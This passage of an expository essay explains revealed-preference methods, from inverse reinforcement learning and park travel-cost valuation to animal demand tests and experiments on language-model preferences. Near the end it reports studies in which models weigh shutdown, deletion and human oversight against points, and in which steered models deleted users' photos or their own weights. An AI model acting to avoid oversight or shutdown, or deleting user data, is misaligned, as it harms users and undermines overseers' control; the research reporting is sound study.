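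For example, suppose a person values a reward one step later at 0.90 of its immediate value, but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer could add to her estimate a bonus of 910 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. On her assumption, the delayed penalty counts as 910 and cancels the bonus, so the addition doesn't change what she expects the person to do. But the person would count the penalty as only 900, so if someone later used this estimate to choose on the person's behalf, entering the room would seem worth an extra 10, which might outweigh everything the person really wants.

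This is a worst case, since few observers would believe in a bonus of 910 and a penalty of 1,000 that nobody can see. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem. Known costs can help, because the observer can reject any reward function that is inconsistent with them, though she must be careful not to rule out the true one.

People may also discount non-exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising −16, and the benefit afterward 30. The agent divides each amount by 1 + t, where t is the number of steps until it arrives. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent joins. Once it has joined, exercising is worth −16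 + 15 = −1, so it would rather go home.

The agent's behavior depends on how it handles this change of mind. An agent that sticks to its original plan joins and exercises. One that doesn't foresee the change joins and then goes home, and one that foresees the change never joins. All three have the same costs and rewards. An observer who knew every cost exactly but assumed fixed preferences might conclude that the agent that joined and went home valued the membership itself.

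### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an extreme case of this problem. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the rewards into behavior and includes all of the person's biases. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function would fit, because each one can be paired with a planner that produces the same behavior.

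Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior fails to identify the true one, because some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that the person cares only about doing whatever they in fact do. Another is that the person wants the opposite of what we think and always chooses what they want least. This second explanation reverses both the rewards and the planner, so it predicts the same behavior as the sensible explanation and is hardly more complicated. The argument is partly informal because it measures simplicity by the length of a computer program, which depends on the programming language.

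Knowing the tolls doesn't remove this ambiguity. The table gives five explanations that all predict the agent will pay a $2 toll 73% of the time and a $6 toll 27% of the time.

| Explanation of the driver's choices | Value of 20 minutes | Assumption that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| She weighs the time and the toll accurately | $4 | |
| She registers only half of each toll | $2 | Drivers notice the whole toll |
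| Delays count twice as much in her decisions as they really matter to her | $2 | Drivers weigh delays accurately |
| She wants to lose time and money, but tends to choose what she wants less | Below zero | Drivers would rather keep their money |
| She chooses by habits unrelated to what she wants | Anything | Drivers choose according to what they want |

Knowing the toll resolves only the ambiguity about units. It shows that the driver acts as if 20 minutes were worth $4. We can conclude that they are worth $4 to her only if the assumptions in the table hold, and adding more tolls won't test those assumptions if she responds to every toll in the same way.

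Hardly anyone would believe the explanation that the driver wants to lose money, and assuming that people prefer to keep their money rules it out. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and conclude that they must share such assumptions. Mistakes about tolls and delays are a more practical worry than the other explanation, because they are plausible and can halve the estimate.

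The observer could look for such mistakes by putting the toll on large signs. If drivers had been taking only half of it into account, the share taking the road would fall from 73% to 50% at $2 and from 27% to 2% at $6, and she would lower her estimate from $4 to $2. But she would be assuming that drivers choose better when they see the full price. If she thought the signs made them worry too much about money, she could keep her estimate of $4.

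## Valuing parks and safety from what people give up

Many parks charge little or nothing to enter, but visitors still give up money and time to get there. Economists treat this travel cost as the price of a visit. They estimate the value of safety in a similar way, from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs.

### Distance as a price

In the 1940s, the US National Park Service asked ten experts how to measure the benefits of its parks. As Earle recounts in *Valuing America's Best Idea* (2025), most of them doubted that anyone could put a dollar value on visitors' enjoyment. Only the economist Harold Hotelling outlined a clear way to do it, in a 1947 letter. He pointed out that people who visit a park must think it worth at least the cost of the trip. Economists could compare how many people come from nearby and from farther away to estimate how visits fall as the cost rises.

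Hotelling's idea had little influence at first. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, Marion Clawson and Jack Knetsch, economists at the think tank Resources for the Future, developed it into the *travel-cost method*. *Constructing markets* (Banzhaf, 2016) describes how they settled on measuring *consumer surplus*, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it, or R − C in dollars.

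The simplest version of the method works with zones:

1. Divide the area around the park into zones, so that everyone in a zone faces about the same travel cost.
2. Estimate the number of visits from each zone by asking a sample of visitors where they live.
3. Divide by the zone's population to get a visit rate.
4. Work out the cost of a round trip from each zone, including time and any entrance fee.
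5. Fit a line or curve relating the visit rate to the cost.
6. Use it to predict how many visits each zone would make at higher costs, and add up the surplus.

Suppose there are three zones of 1,000 people each.

| Zone | Cost of a trip | Visits | Average surplus per visit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | $10 | 300 | $15 | $4,500 |
| Middle | $20 | 200 | $10 | $2,000 |
| Far | $30 | 100 | $5 | $500 |

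The visits fall on the line 400 − 10 × cost, which reaches zero at $40. On that line, people in the near zone would make 200 visits instead of 300 if each trip cost $20 instead of $10, so 100 of their current visits must be worth between $10 and $20. The same reasoning at higher costs implies that their visits range in value from just over $10 to almost $40. Subtracting the $10 cost leaves a surplus that ranges from zero to $30 and averages $15 a visit. Over all three zones, the surplus is $7,000, or about $11.67 a visit.

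Revenue from entrance fees would be a poor measure of this value. A free park collects nothing, and even the most profitable single fee, $12.50, would cut visits from 600 to 250 and raise only $3,125.

Nobody in the near zone has faced a $30 cost, so the calculation assumes that people there would respond to it as people in the far zone do. Most objections to the method are reasons to doubt this assumption or the cost figures.

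### Surveys and phone records

Economists now often study individual visitors instead of zones. Bayham, Enriquez and Richardson (2026), in *Are mobile device location data a substitute for travel cost surveys?*, calculated the cost for someone who drives to a park as:

cost = 2 × (driving and hotel costs ÷ people sharing them + ⅓ × hourly wage × hours) + entrance fee

Suppose a woman earns $61,200 a year, or $30 an hour over 2,040 working hours. She and a friend drive 150 miles to a park, which takes three hours each way, and split the driving costs. At 25.8 cents a mile, the average for 2023, her share for the round trip is $38.70. Six hours at a third of her wage add $60, and a $10 entrance fee brings the total to $108.70. More than half of this total is the value of her time, which she doesn't pay to anyone.

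Bayham and colleagues then fitted a curve on which each extra dollar of cost reduces the expected number of trips by the same percentage:

log(expected trips) = a + b × cost + the effects of age, income and household size

On this curve, the average surplus per trip is −1/b. If an extra dollar cuts trips by 0.4%, b is about −0.004 and the surplus is about $250.

They applied the method to 17 US national park sites. The average surplus was $252 a trip using individual survey answers, $228 using the same answers grouped by ZIP code, and $214 using phone location records instead of the survey.

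These averages are close, but the estimates for particular sites often differ widely. The correlation between the grouped survey estimates and the phone estimates was only 0.41. Gauley River National Recreation Area ranked first of the 17 sites in the grouped survey data and fifteenth in the phone data. The phone data may cover different visitors than the survey does. At the Everglades, the average travel cost was above $900 in the survey but $162 in the phone data, which probably included many more local people. Bayham and colleagues conclude that phone data can fill gaps between surveys but can't simply replace them.

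### When there is another park nearby

When people rarely visit a park, the reason may be that they have a good alternative, not that the trip is expensive. Suppose the far zone in our example is next to a second park. Some of the zone's residents would visit the first park if the second didn't exist, so the line falls too steeply and we underestimate the surplus. If the second park is next to the near zone instead, the line falls too gently and we overestimate the surplus.

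Economists can include the cost of reaching alternatives in the equation, or they can model the choice between parks directly. In a *site-choice model*, a person compares all the parks and the option of staying home, and usually picks the one with the highest utility. As with the toll road, the money coefficient converts utilities to dollars. In the simplest version, the average surplus each time the person chooses is:

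surplus = (1/β) × ln(1 + the sum of exp(β(R − C)) over all parks)

Here R and C are the value and cost of visiting a park in dollars, β is the person's consistency per dollar, and the 1 stands for staying home. Suppose β is 0.1 and there are two parks, each worth exactly what it costs to reach. The surplus is positive, about $11.00, because the person's circumstances vary and on some days one of the parks is worth well more than the trip costs. If one park closes, the surplus falls by $4.10 to $6.90, because the person can often go to the other. Closing the second park as well would cost another $6.90. So the value of a park depends on which others are open, and adding up the losses from closing each park on its own understates their combined value.

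Earle used a more detailed model of this kind for 140 US national parks. In the model, people choose each month whether to visit a park, which one, and whether to drive or fly. Each park gets a score for how attractive it is apart from travel costs. Earle estimates that the parks provided a surplus of about $10 billion a year between 2005 and 2019, four times the Park Service's 2019 operating budget.

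A park's total surplus is a poor guide to how much people like it. Gateway National Recreation Area, near New York City, generates a surplus of $492 million a year, compared with $333 million for Grand Canyon. Millions of people can reach Gateway cheaply, while remoteness limits the surplus from Yellowstone and Glacier, two of the most attractive parks in summer. Earle estimates that between 17% and 44% of each park's surplus comes from relieving crowding elsewhere.

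### The price of an hour on the road

Travel time is the hardest cost to price. Longer distances raise both money costs and travel time, so economists can rarely separate the two effects as they could with the toll road, and they usually assume a price for time instead. Bayham and colleagues describe a third of the wage as standard in travel-cost studies. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reports that the US Department of Transportation recommends half of hourly median household income for local personal travel.

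The estimated surplus depends heavily on the price assumed for visitors' time, even when their behavior is the same. Suppose the trips in our zonal example cost $10, $20 and $30 in money alone, and also take one, two and three hours. If an hour is worth $5, the full costs are $15, $30 and $45. The line then reaches zero at $60 instead of $40, and the total surplus rises from $7,000 to $10,500. If an hour is worth $10, the surplus is $14,000, double the original estimate.

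Amoako-Tuffour and Martínez-Espiñeira (2012), in *Leisure and the net opportunity cost of travel time in recreation demand*, tested this with data from 854 households that visited Gros Morne, a remote national park in Newfoundland, Canada. They compared the usual third of the wage with fractions they chose to fit the number of trips people made.

| Price of an hour of travel | Surplus per person per trip (Canadian dollars) |
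|---|---|
| One-third of the wage | $1,761 |
| The same fraction for everyone, chosen to fit the data (−6.7%) | $582 |
| A fraction that varies between households, chosen to fit the data (average 0.8%) | $403 |

The highest estimate is more than four times the lowest. The versions with a fitted price of time match the trips better, but that price may also reflect errors in the money costs. The researchers assumed a fixed cost per kilometer and didn't know how everyone had traveled for the whole journey. If they overstated the money costs of long trips, the fitted price of time would be too low, offsetting the error. They warn that results from such a remote park may not apply to ordinary ones.

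Still, a low value of time is plausible for people on vacation, who usually aren't giving up pay. Economists can allow for differences in people's work. In a 1987 study, Nancy Bockstael and colleagues found that people with fixed working hours traded time for money at $60 an hour, compared with $17 for those with flexible hours. People who can't take time off when they want to may value their free hours more than their wage suggests.

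Leaving out the cost of time altogether can also skew the estimate. Hedges (2018) valued a year of visits to US Forest Service wilderness areas at $197 million without that cost and $605 million with it.

The price assigned to time also affects who seems to value parks most. Creel (2025), in *The National Value of Local Outdoor Recreation over the Past 20 Years*, studied short outings such as walks, for which travel time is nearly the whole cost. When Creel priced time at a third of each person's wage, the average outing was worth $18, and outings by the richest fifth of Americans were worth about ten times as much as those by the poorest fifth. Creel then priced travel at what it would cost to hire someone to provide the same service, as national accountants do for housework. The average changed little, to $15, but the ratio between the richest and poorest fifths fell to about 1.5.

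The second method produces an accounting value rather than an estimate of what people would pay, so the two ratios measure slightly different things. But the first ratio largely reflects the higher price put on rich people's time, so it doesn't show that they like walks ten times as much.

### Why people came, and where they chose to live

**Trips with several purposes.** Someone who flies across the country to see her sister and spends an afternoon at a nearby park didn't pay the airfare for the park. Economists usually leave such visits out. Earle dropped the roughly 46% of visits that weren't the main purpose of a trip. Amoako-Tuffour and Martínez-Espiñeira asked people how much Gros Morne had influenced their decision to come to Newfoundland, and excluded non-residents who rated its influence below 3 out of 10. Excluding these visits avoids counting the whole airfare, but it also gives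 them no value, so the park's total is probably too low.

**Enjoying the journey.** If visitors enjoy the scenic drive, the full travel cost overstates what the destination is worth to them, as with the man who enjoys climbing to the café. Analysts usually handle this by subtracting the enjoyment from the price of travel time. The price of −6.7% of the wage at Gros Morne would mean that visitors gained slightly from each hour on the road. But we can't tell from the trips alone how much of this was enjoyment and how much was having nothing more valuable to do.

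Keen hikers may choose to live close to a park. People in the near zone then visit more often partly because they like the park more, and people in the far zone would visit less even if the trip cost them the same. If this explains half of the fall in visits with distance in our example, an extra dollar of travel cost prevents 5 visits per zone instead of 10, and the true surplus is $14,000 instead of $7,000. The hikers may also pay higher rents to live near the park, which the travel-cost method does not count.

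Economists can adjust for age, income and other characteristics, but these may not capture how keen people are on visiting parks. They can also compare how often the same person would visit if the journey were longer or shorter. In *Valuing Recreation Opportunities Near Urban Areas*, González-Ramírez, Meyer and Liao (2026) surveyed people at two state parks in New York and combined their actual trips with their answers about how often they would come if the journey were shorter. This removes lasting differences in keenness between people, but it relies on them predicting their own behavior correctly.

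Researchers who interview visitors at the park miss everyone who never comes. They also oversample frequent visitors, since someone who comes ten times a year is ten times as likely to be there on a given day as someone who comes once. Economists can correct for both problems statistically, as Amoako-Tuffour and Martínez-Espiñeira did.

They can't correct for people who value the park without wanting to visit it. Someone may be glad that a wilderness in Alaska exists but never go there. The economist John Krutilla drew attention to such *existence values* in 1967, and the travel-cost method counts them as zero. Earle cites a survey that put the total value of the national park system and its programs, including existence value, at $92 billion a year. That figure covers more than the 140 parks in Earle's model, so existence value doesn't explain the whole difference between it and Earle's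 estimate of $10 billion.

### What workers accept for danger

Economists can also measure how much people value avoiding a small risk of death. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 and pays $1,000 more. If 10,000 people take the dangerous job, their employers pay them an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies. Economists call this figure the *value of a statistical life*:

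value of a statistical life = extra pay ÷ extra risk of death

The $10 million figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks of death. Nobody in the example has agreed to die for that sum, and most people would refuse any amount of money for certain death.

Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, version effective from March 2026) sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. If a road project cuts the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of a million people, it prevents ten deaths on average, which the department would value at $142 million.

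The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The department has since raised it to reflect prices and incomes, so the increase isn't new evidence that workers care more about danger. In *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), the department also told analysts to test their conclusions with values of $5.2 million and $12.9 million. That range would now be about $8 million to $20 million if scaled up by the same proportion as the main figure.

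Wages can mislead an economist about the value of safety in several ways:

- **Workers may misjudge the risk.** If they think the extra risk is 2 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 10,000, the $1,000 reflects a value of $5 million, not $10 million. If they underestimate the risk, the calculated value is too low.
- **Dangerous jobs are often unpleasant in other ways.** If $400 of the premium compensates for noise and dirt, only $600 is for the risk, and the value is $6 million.
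- **Workers choose their jobs.** Employers need to attract only the people who mind danger least, so the premium may be too small for everyone else.
- **Richer people buy more safety.** People who can command high wages often choose jobs that are both safe and well paid. Unless economists compare workers with similar skills, dangerous work can seem to carry no premium at all.

Journals may also be more willing to publish studies that find a large premium, which would raise the average of the published estimates.

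Wages also provide little evidence of how much safety is worth to people who don't work. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued reducing children's risk of death at twice the adult rate, or up to about $26 million. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages. Children don't choose their risks, so evidence about the right figure has to come from what adults will give up to keep them safe.

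### Asking people what they would pay

If people's behavior doesn't reveal what something is worth to them, economists can ask them. In *contingent valuation*, economists describe a change, such as cleaner air, and a way of paying for it, such as a tax, and ask survey respondents whether they would pay. The method can estimate existence values, which can't be measured by counting trips, and the value of reducing risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

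Banzhaf traces the first real application to Robert Davis, who interviewed visitors to the Maine woods for a dissertation in the early 1960s. Davis asked each visitor whether they would still have come if the trip had cost a certain amount more. He then raised the amount until a visitor who had said yes said no, or lowered it until one who had said no said yes. Like the earlier method, this narrows a value to between an accepted and a refused cost, but nobody paid anything. Davis and Knetsch later found that the interviews and the travel-cost method gave similar values for the same area.

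Economists doubted surveys long before this. Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that selfish people would misstate how much they value shared goods. People have a reason to exaggerate how much they value cleaner air if they expect others to pay for it, and to understate it if they expect to be billed whatever amount they name.

Researchers also found survey answers that didn't fit standard economic theory. The theory predicts that the most people would pay for something should usually be close to the least they would accept to give it up, and comparisons of the two amounts became a major source of controversy. Some people seemed to be expressing general support for the environment rather than valuing the particular change in the survey. Banzhaf writes that economists could respond to these anomalies by blaming badly designed surveys, rejecting the method, or concluding that the answers were right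 and the theory of how people choose was wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues took the last view.

The dispute became much more heated after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989. Surveys could raise the damages by including people who would never see the coast, and Exxon funded a lot of research criticizing the method. In 1993, a panel of economists led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that good surveys were reliable enough to be a starting point for assessing damages in court. They recommended in-person interviews that asked people to vote yes or no on a specific tax. They also preferred asking what people would pay to protect something over asking what compensation they would demand for losing it, because this gives more cautious estimates.

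To measure the error directly, researchers can offer the same thing to two groups, asking one what it would pay and having the other actually pay. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies that compared hypothetical and actual payments. In the median comparison, the hypothetical payment was 1.35 times the actual one. The gap was far larger in some comparisons, so economists can't correct every survey by dividing its answers by 1.35. The same error may arise when AI developers ask people what they would pay for one answer over another.

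Comparisons with travel-cost studies and similar methods suggest the opposite error, that surveys understate values. In 1996, Richard Carson and colleagues collected 616 such comparisons from 83 studies and found that the survey value averaged 0.89 times the value inferred from behavior. But values inferred from behavior aren't actual payments, and they depend on assumptions such as the price of time. At Gros Morne, a survey value of $1,000 per trip would seem far too low compared with the estimate that prices time at a third of the wage, and far too high compared with the other two.

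## What animals and language models will pay

We can't ask a mink how much it values a swim. A language model can answer questions about what it values, but its answers may only reflect what its developers trained it to say. Researchers have therefore given both animals and models choices in which they must give something up or endure something unpleasant to get what they want.

### Heavier doors

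In a *consumer-demand test*, an experimenter makes an animal work for something, for example by pushing a weighted door or pressing a lever, and increases the required work in steps. The most work the animal does to get it is its *reservation price*. The experimenter also records how fast use falls as the required work increases. Demand is *inelastic* if use barely falls.

Suppose a mink visits a pool 40 times a week when the door weighs 0.25 kg and 32 times when it weighs 1 kg, while the same increase in door weight cuts its visits to a plastic tunnel from 40 to 10. With the lighter door, the pool and the tunnel look equally attractive. But the elasticity of demand, the slope of log visits against log door weight, is about −0.16 for the pool and −1 for the tunnel, so the mink gives up pool visits much less readily as the door gets heavier.

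The zoologist Marian Dawkins first let hens choose between enclosures without having to give up food or companions. In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, Dawkins (1977) found that hens showed no preference between a battery cage and a large indoor pen. They clearly preferred an outside run to the cage, but their earlier experience strongly influenced the choice. The Animal Welfare Institute quotes Dawkins's finding that hens kept in battery cages preferred the run only once they had got used to it. To find out how strong the preference was, Dawkins then made hens choose between the run and food or companions.

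In *From an animal's point of view*, Dawkins (1990) later proposed that the price an animal will pay to reach or escape a situation indicates how the animal feels about it. On this view, an animal is very likely to suffer if it is deprived of something for which it has inelastic demand.

In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) applied this idea to mink, which farmers keep in small wire cages. According to a draft of the paper, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, each of 16 mink had an ordinary farm cage and seven extra compartments. Six compartments held one resource each (a pool of water, a raised platform, new objects every day, a second nest site, toys or a tunnel), and the seventh was empty. The researchers added no weight to the entrance doors at first, then 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 kg, for a week each.

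The pool ranked first on all four measures: reservation price, elasticity, total effort spent and consumer surplus. The researchers calculated one version of the surplus with the travel-cost method, treating the weight of the door as the cost of the trip. The agreement is reassuring because these measures can conflict. A mink that visited a compartment once a week, however heavy the door, would have perfectly inelastic demand but would spend little effort. Down To Earth's *Caged minks' dream* reports that the second nest site ranked next and the extra space last. The empty compartment served as a control, since mink that just liked pushing doors or having more room should have worked as hard to enter it as to reach the pool.

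The researchers also blocked access to some of the resources for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the urine of 14 mink. Cortisol rose by 50% without food and by 34% without the pool, but did not rise when they blocked the second nest site or the empty compartment. The draft reports no significant difference between the responses to losing food and losing the pool. However, the test statistic it gives (t = 2.47) would normally indicate a significant difference (p of about 0.03), so either the number or the conclusion is wrong. Mink that became more active without the pool also tended to release more cortisol, so some of the rise may reflect movement rather than distress.

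*The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* reports that mink consistently place a high value on swimming water in consumer-demand experiments, but calls the scientific evidence as a whole disparate.

### Food as a yardstick, and three objections

We know what a door weighs, but not how unpleasant it is for a mink to push, so it helps to compare the pool with food. Suppose a strong mink will push up to 1.2 kg for the pool and 1.5 kg for food, while a weak one will push up to 0.8 kg and 1 kg. Both will push 80% as much weight for the pool as for food, although the strong mink's limits are much higher. We also know that mink need food, so if a mink works as persistently for a pool, the pool is probably important to it.

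An animal values food more when it is hungry, so an experimenter who measures other goals against food has to control when the animal last ate. Researchers made hens at several levels of hunger choose between food and litter for scratching and dustbathing. They found no evidence that the hens treated litter as a necessity, but considered the results preliminary.

*Operant animal welfare*, a review of such experiments, describes a vigorous debate about whether researchers apply the economic analogy correctly. One issue is whether the animal can get the resource elsewhere. In a *closed economy*, like the mink's, the animal must work for all of it, while in an *open economy* the experimenter also provides some for free. An animal that refuses to work in an open economy may be waiting for the free supply.

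Results also depend on how long each visit lasts. A mink that can stay as long as it likes may respond to a heavier door by making fewer but longer visits. If it goes from 20 visits of 3 minutes to 6 visits of 10 minutes, it makes 70% fewer visits but still swims for an hour. Cutting every visit short would prevent this, but an animal that wants to sleep in a nest would then seem to place no value on it.

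Finally, an animal may want something only because it can see it or has got used to it. The cortisol results show that mink reacted to losing a pool they had been using, but not that mink miss a pool if they have never seen one. Researchers could test for both effects by comparing mink with and without swimming experience, and hiding the pool from some mink in each group.

### Points against pain

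The difficulty with language models is that they produce answers too readily. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included a welfare assessment in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed that a later model responds to questions about its welfare as if someone had trained it how to respond. Claude Opus 5's responses to him included a warning against taking its self-reports at face value, as he describes in *Claude Opus 5*.

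Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, tried to avoid self-reports by adapting the animal experiments. They asked nine models to maximize their points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. They also told the models that choosing 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain", and described its intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". A model could avoid the pain by choosing 2 and giving up one point. The researchers ran each version 50 times.

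When choosing 3 brought no pain, all nine models chose it every time. On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the third point when the pain was low and gave it up when the pain was high. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra step of pain cut the odds of choosing 3 by 94%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain. In another version, choosing 2 brought pleasure. GPT-4o gave up a point when the pleasure was high enough, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

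These models are now old, and later work suggests that the results are sensitive to how the prompt is written. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) repeated the game with a small model, Gemma 2 9B. The model chose the pleasurable option about 98% of the time when the prompt gave the pleasure as a number, but 0.25% of the time when the prompt described it in words.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain and pleasure with things that might matter more to an AI system: less computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, deletion, human oversight and free time. They tested 48 model-outcome pairs, each at 11 intensities. Intensity significantly affected the model's choices in 23 pairs, but the researchers classed only 5 as showing coherent trade-offs and found no trade-off in 26.

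### Coins, chores and better essays

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let three Claude models move between four virtual rooms and read letters. One room had letters on topics the model had said it liked, another had letters criticizing it, and the other two had coding problems and repetitive tasks. In the cost condition, the model had 200 coins and had to pay 20 to enter the preferred room and 2 to enter the room with criticism. In the reward condition, it earned 2 coins for entering the preferred room and 20 for entering the room with criticism. The table shows the average number of letters each model read per session, over 10 sessions in each condition.

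| Model | Room | Free | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Preferred | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4 | Critical | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | Preferred | 9.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Sonnet 4 | Critical | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Preferred | about 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Critical | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

We can't tell from Tagliabue and Dung's results how many coins a letter was worth to any of the models. Opus 4's demand looked inelastic, because it kept reading the letters it preferred when they cost ten times as much. But the coins bought nothing else, and Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save them. The models also paid for each entry to a room, not for each letter, so they could have read all 20 letters there for one fee, which Sonnet 4 failed to understand.

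In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models do the work they chose. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a given number of times and doing it twice as many times. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and some were creative, such as writing metaphors. When the two kinds of task required the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This difference was larger in more capable models. The correlation was clear among the nine models that always reason before answering (r = 0.83) and less certain among the nine that don't (r = 0.58, p = 0.10).

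A model that values an outcome might also work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a ranking that predicted 94% of its other choices. Then they asked it to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and incident reports, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

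The models' rankings of outcomes predicted their choices but not how well they worked. Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. The models could do better, because urging them to try harder improved the work in 25 of the 28. However, their work did get worse when success would fund something harmful.

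Developers have also given models choices that involve trade-offs. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model chose an intervention to improve its own welfare over a minor gain in helpfulness 83% of the time. This suggests that it values its welfare more than a little helpfulness, but we can't tell how much more from the percentage alone. To find out, Anthropic would need to increase the loss of helpfulness until the model stopped choosing the intervention.

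### Separating preferences from mistakes

A model may also give something up because it planned badly. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated preferences and mistakes together. Three models played three games in which they could gain or lose tokens, affect a partner's earnings and help or harm the environment. The researchers assumed that each model valued the outcome of a game as:

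U = (1/10) × {m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + nE}

Here X is the model's own earnings, Y the partner's and E the effect on the environment. The weights on money, equality and the environment are m, q and n, and a is the share of m that goes to the partner. The sizes of m, q and n must add up to 1, because the observer could not otherwise separate their scale from the model's consistency β.

Suppose that each token a model contributes to a shared fund returns 0.6 tokens to the model and 0.8 to its partner, so contributing a token costs the model 0.4. If the model cares only about money, it should contribute when a is above one third. A model that contributes nothing may be selfish, or it may have failed to consider later rounds. The full method therefore also estimates β, how much the model discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, its tendency to repeat itself and how often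 it chooses at random.

The researchers also gave the models ten established tests of preference, such as dividing money between themselves and someone else, and five new ones. All three models valued their partner's earnings about as much as their own in these tests, but gave those earnings almost no weight in the games. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in another, so the games revealed something fairly stable that the preference tests missed. As with the drivers and the toll road, though, the accuracy of the estimates depends on which mistakes the method allows for.

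### Is a lost point a cost?

A mink pushing a door uses energy and time that it could have used for something else, but a model that gives up a point in Keeling and colleagues' game loses nothing it could have used later, because the game ends once it names a number.

One reply is that the model gives up success at the task. The researchers told it to maximize points, developers train models to follow instructions, and every model took the third point when there was no reason not to. Forgoing an option that one otherwise always takes is a kind of cost. This seems right, but it means that the model may only be deciding which part of the prompt matters more, the goal of getting points or the warning about pain.

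Making models do the work they choose gives the choice a real consequence. Wang and colleagues use the amount of text a model produces as a stand-in for effort, though they acknowledge that it may not capture exertion in a model. It's also unclear whether producing text is a cost to the model. A model doesn't tire as a mink does, and someone else pays for the electricity. Some models even tended to choose the longer version of creative tasks, like the man who climbs the hill because he enjoys it. The preference for shorter tedious tasks is therefore good evidence about which work models choose, but we can't use words of output as a common measure of cost, as we might use kilograms.

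### A preference or a pattern in text?

Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. On that definition, a disposition that a model learned from text still counts, just as a person's taste for spicy food is real even if it came from their upbringing. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were less likely to choose in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Two other findings support the view that models have preferences in this sense. Results from two of Abels and colleagues' games could predict each other, and *Model Welfare*, another summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model's expressed preferences correlated with internal representations of emotion.

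Alternatively, the model may produce whatever choice fits the prompt. People in human writing often put up with mild pain but avoid agony, so a model could reproduce that trade-off without wanting to avoid anything. This would explain why the choice can depend on whether the prompt uses numbers or words. It also fits another of Abels and colleagues' results. When they described a persona who cared only about its own earnings, the average estimate of a in the games was 0.05, and when they described one who cared only about its partner's, it was 0.93. A few sentences changed the models' choices, so any preference may belong to the role rather than the model.

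Even harmful choices that look like attempts to escape pain can have another explanation. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a pattern of internal activity associated with pain in 25 models. When they strengthened it in some of these models, the models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% normally. These choices don't show that the models would accept almost any loss for relief, because they pressed the buttons even when doing so offered no relief, and one model usually chose a harmful deletion over a harmless one. The researchers concluded that the change had mostly disrupted the models' avoidance of harm.

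Several tests could help to separate a preference from a pattern in text:

- **Change the wording but not the offer.** A preference should survive a switch from numbers to words, or a change in the order of the options.
- **Change the price.** Avoiding pain always cost one point in Keeling and colleagues' game. If it cost 100 points, a model that weighs pain against points should put up with more pain. One that reacts to the word "intense" should switch at the same place as before.
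- **Replace the pain with a meaningless word.** If a model also avoids a "blip" of intensity 8, it is probably reacting to the number.
- **Change the currency.** If a model will pay 10 coins to enter a room and write 500 words to earn 10 coins, it should also write about 500 words to enter the room.
- **Let the model find out for itself.** Mink learned about the pool by swimming in it, not by reading a description. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg included a version in which models could learn what unlabeled buttons did only by pressing them.

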